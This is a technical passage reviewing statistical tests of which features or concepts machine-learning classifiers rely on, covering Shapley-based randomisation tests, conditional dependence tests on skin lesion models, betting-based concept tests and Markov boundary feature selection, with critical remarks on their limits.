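
Teneggi and colleagues show that each contribution corresponds to a conditional randomisation test for a single case. The null hypothesis is that fixing feature j does not change the distribution of the output once C is fixed. For outputs between 0 and 1 and a large number of draws, the expected p-value is at most 1 − γ, where γ is the contribution. A contribution therefore guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only if it exceeds 0.95.

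They also combine the tests for all the sets C into a single test of whether the feature matters given at least one of them. The expected p-value of this test is at most 2(1 − φ), where φ is the feature's Shapley value, so φ must be at least 0.975 to guarantee an expected p-value of at most 0.05. In their patient example, weight has a Shapley value of 0.35, age 0.30, height 0.20 and blood pressure 0.15. Even for weight, the bound is 1.3, which is uninformative because no p-value exceeds 1.

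Teneggi and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects malaria-infected cells in images of blood smears. The dataset had 1,425 images, and the network's validation accuracy was above 99%. They divided each image into four quadrants and calculated all eight contributions for each quadrant.

In an image with one infected quadrant, that quadrant had a Shapley value of about 1, and all eight of its tests rejected the null hypothesis. In another image, two quadrants contained infected cells, and each had a value of about 0.5. The tests for each rejected only when the other was not held fixed, because either quadrant alone was enough for a positive prediction. Neither would have counted as important in a test that conditions on all the remaining quadrants, as the definition of strong relevance does.

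Smaller conditioning sets can avoid this mistake but can make an unused feature appear to matter. If the set contains neither fever column, fixing F also fixes F′ in every realistic draw, so F seems to affect the prediction although the model uses only F′. The blood smear experiment avoided this problem by replacing hidden quadrants with an average image instead of realistic draws, which is closer to changing the inputs directly.

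### Tests that condition on the true label

Reimers, Runge and Denzler developed a test for features that are not themselves inputs, such as the symmetry of a lesion. They conclude that the classifier uses the feature if the feature and the prediction are dependent given the true label.

The first test used a small network that distinguished images of a box from images of a cross. Seven patterns of pixels appeared only in boxes, and the network was designed so that it could detect only one pattern. All seven were almost perfectly correlated with the output, but only the one the network had learned remained significantly correlated after controlling for the class. Random noise in the pixels made this possible, because within each class the output varied only with the noise in the pattern the network used.

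Without such variation, the test cannot detect even complete reliance on a feature. In the biographies that Marks and colleagues used for training, gender determined profession exactly, so the predictions of a classifier that used only gender would be independent of gender given profession.

The test can also flag a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model of infection severity uses only fever. Among patients with the same severity, days off work still have a correlation of 0.53 with the model's predictions, because fever leads to days off. The test would flag days off work even though changing them never changes the output. The argument for the method excludes this case through the assumption that, given the label, the remaining features are independent of the one under test.

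In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) applied the method to 23 outputs of skin lesion classifiers. They used three tests (partial correlation, a decision-tree test and a kernel test) and counted a feature as used if at least two rejected conditional independence.

By this rule, 20 of the outputs used the patient's age and 22 used coloured patches beside the lesion. Every image with a patch showed a benign lesion, so a classifier could have learned to use the patches as a shortcut. Pasting patches into other images would be a good way to check this. The result for age is less clear because the classifiers saw only images. They may have responded to signs of age in the skin or to differences between the lesions of older and younger patients.

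As a check, the study included four features with little or no medical relevance, such as the angle of the lesion in the photograph. A majority of the tests flagged these features in 3 of 92 cases in the study's results, although its text gives the number as two. The kernel test alone flagged 12 at a nominal significance level of 1%. Some of these may be real associations, since one of the features was a crude measure of symmetry.

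The two studies by Reimers and colleagues also reached opposite results on symmetry. The earlier one found that a prize-winning classifier used symmetry for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, but not for melanoma. The 2021 study trained several versions of that classifier and found that all nine melanoma outputs used asymmetry and none of the six keratosis outputs did. The studies used different images, tests and ways of scoring symmetry, so an audit's result can depend heavily on such choices.

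### Testing named concepts

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a concept that the user names matters to an image classifier. They use models such as CLIP, which represent images and words as embeddings in the same space. The inner product of an image's embedding with that of a word, such as "stick", measures how much of the concept the image contains. They define three kinds of importance:

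- A concept is globally important if the prediction depends on its score across many images.
- It is globally conditionally important if this dependence remains given the scores of all the other concepts on the user's list.
- It is locally important for one image if fixing its score changes the distribution of the prediction, given the scores of some other concepts.

For example, predictions of "dog" may depend on "stick" across many images but not once the scores for "tail" and "paws" are known.

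Each test is a series of bets that real data will look different from data in which the concept makes no difference. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In the global conditional test, each round compares an image's real score for the concept with a score drawn from that concept's distribution given the other concepts. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the wealth after every image and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the bettor gained 25% in every round, it would reach 20 in 14 rounds.

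Stopping early saves computation, and Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject. To keep the expected share of false findings at 5% when testing 20 concepts, they require a wealth of 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second, and so on. In large samples, *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) controls the same error rate for pairs of features. Its guarantee holds for the specific models a user has fitted, not only on average over models they might have trained.

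Teneggi and Sulam checked their tests on a network that counts coloured digits, trained on 50,000 artificial images. They knew the true distribution of the digits. The false rejection rate stayed within its limit with a Gaussian kernel, but with a linear kernel the conditional test almost never rejected, even when the dependence was real.

The test found that the number of green fives mattered to the predicted number of red threes, while a standard method for highlighting relevant pixels marked only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam see this as a limitation of the highlighting. But a network that looked only at red threes and counted them perfectly would give the same test result, because the images were designed so that the number of green fives affected the number of red threes.

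One evaluation compared concept rankings from eight vision-language models on photographs of animals. For each species, it tested ten concepts that people had marked as present and ten marked as absent, and counted each method's top ten as important. The F1 score was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test, and 0.53 for a simple linear model built on the concepts. A random ranking would score 0.50 on average, so the conditional test did only slightly better than chance. The annotations record what people see in the animals, which may differ from what the models use.

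The result of a conditional test also depends on which concepts the user lists. An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so 20 concepts leave much of it undetermined. If the list were long and varied enough, the concepts left after removing any one would still determine the whole embedding, and therefore the prediction. The test would then find no concept important, for the same reason that it misses duplicated columns.

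Audits for discrimination can have this problem too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests whether a ranking depends on protected attributes given the features relevant to the task. In simulations, its method, Condor, rejected independence when the attributes directly influenced the ranking. But if the task features determined a protected attribute, no such test could detect that attribute's influence.

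### Restricting the inputs before training

A developer can also prevent a model from using certain columns by leaving them out of training. *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (Bhattacharyya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping only the columns in the target's estimated Markov boundary. The model then cannot use the other columns, but this does not show how it uses the ones that remain.

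The method uses a fast approximation to the KCI test. With 50,000 cases and 15 conditioning variables, one setting of this test had a false rejection rate of 81%. A more accurate setting reduced the rate to 1% but took over five times as long. The method therefore divides the numerical features into small groups of correlated features. It searches one group at a time, after using XGBoost to remove the effects of features selected from other groups. In simulations with 51 or 52 features, it recovered the Markov boundary with average F1 scores between 0.97 and 1.

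Bhattacharyya and colleagues then tried it on two real datasets: hourly bicycle rentals and credit card defaults in Taiwan. The table gives the squared error in predicting the logarithm of rentals and the log loss for defaults.

| Data and model | All features, training | All features, test | Selected features, training | Selected features, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals, XGBoost | 0.060 | 0.368 | 0.117 | 0.367 |
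| Rentals, neural network | 0.128 | 0.380 | 0.161 | 0.345 |
| Defaults, XGBoost | 0.402 | 0.430 | 0.416 | 0.431 |
| Defaults, neural network | 0.422 | 0.437 | 0.422 | 0.432 |

The paper concludes that selection makes models more robust because the gap between training and test error is smaller. For XGBoost, however, the gap shrank almost entirely because the training error rose. The neural networks improved on the test data, by 9% for rentals and 1% for defaults. The results support the claim that a model can predict about as well with a shorter list of features as with the full one, which is useful for interpretation.

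These results are weak evidence about distribution shift because only the rental models were tested under a known change of setting, with training data from 2011 and predictions for 2012. If rentals rose by 65% between the years under otherwise identical conditions, that alone would add about 0.25 to the squared error. Selecting the Markov boundary cannot correct this error because the rise would be a change in the target's own mechanism.

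The selection also kept "ambient temperature" and dropped the closely related column "temperature". The study did not test what would happen if the two columns diverged.
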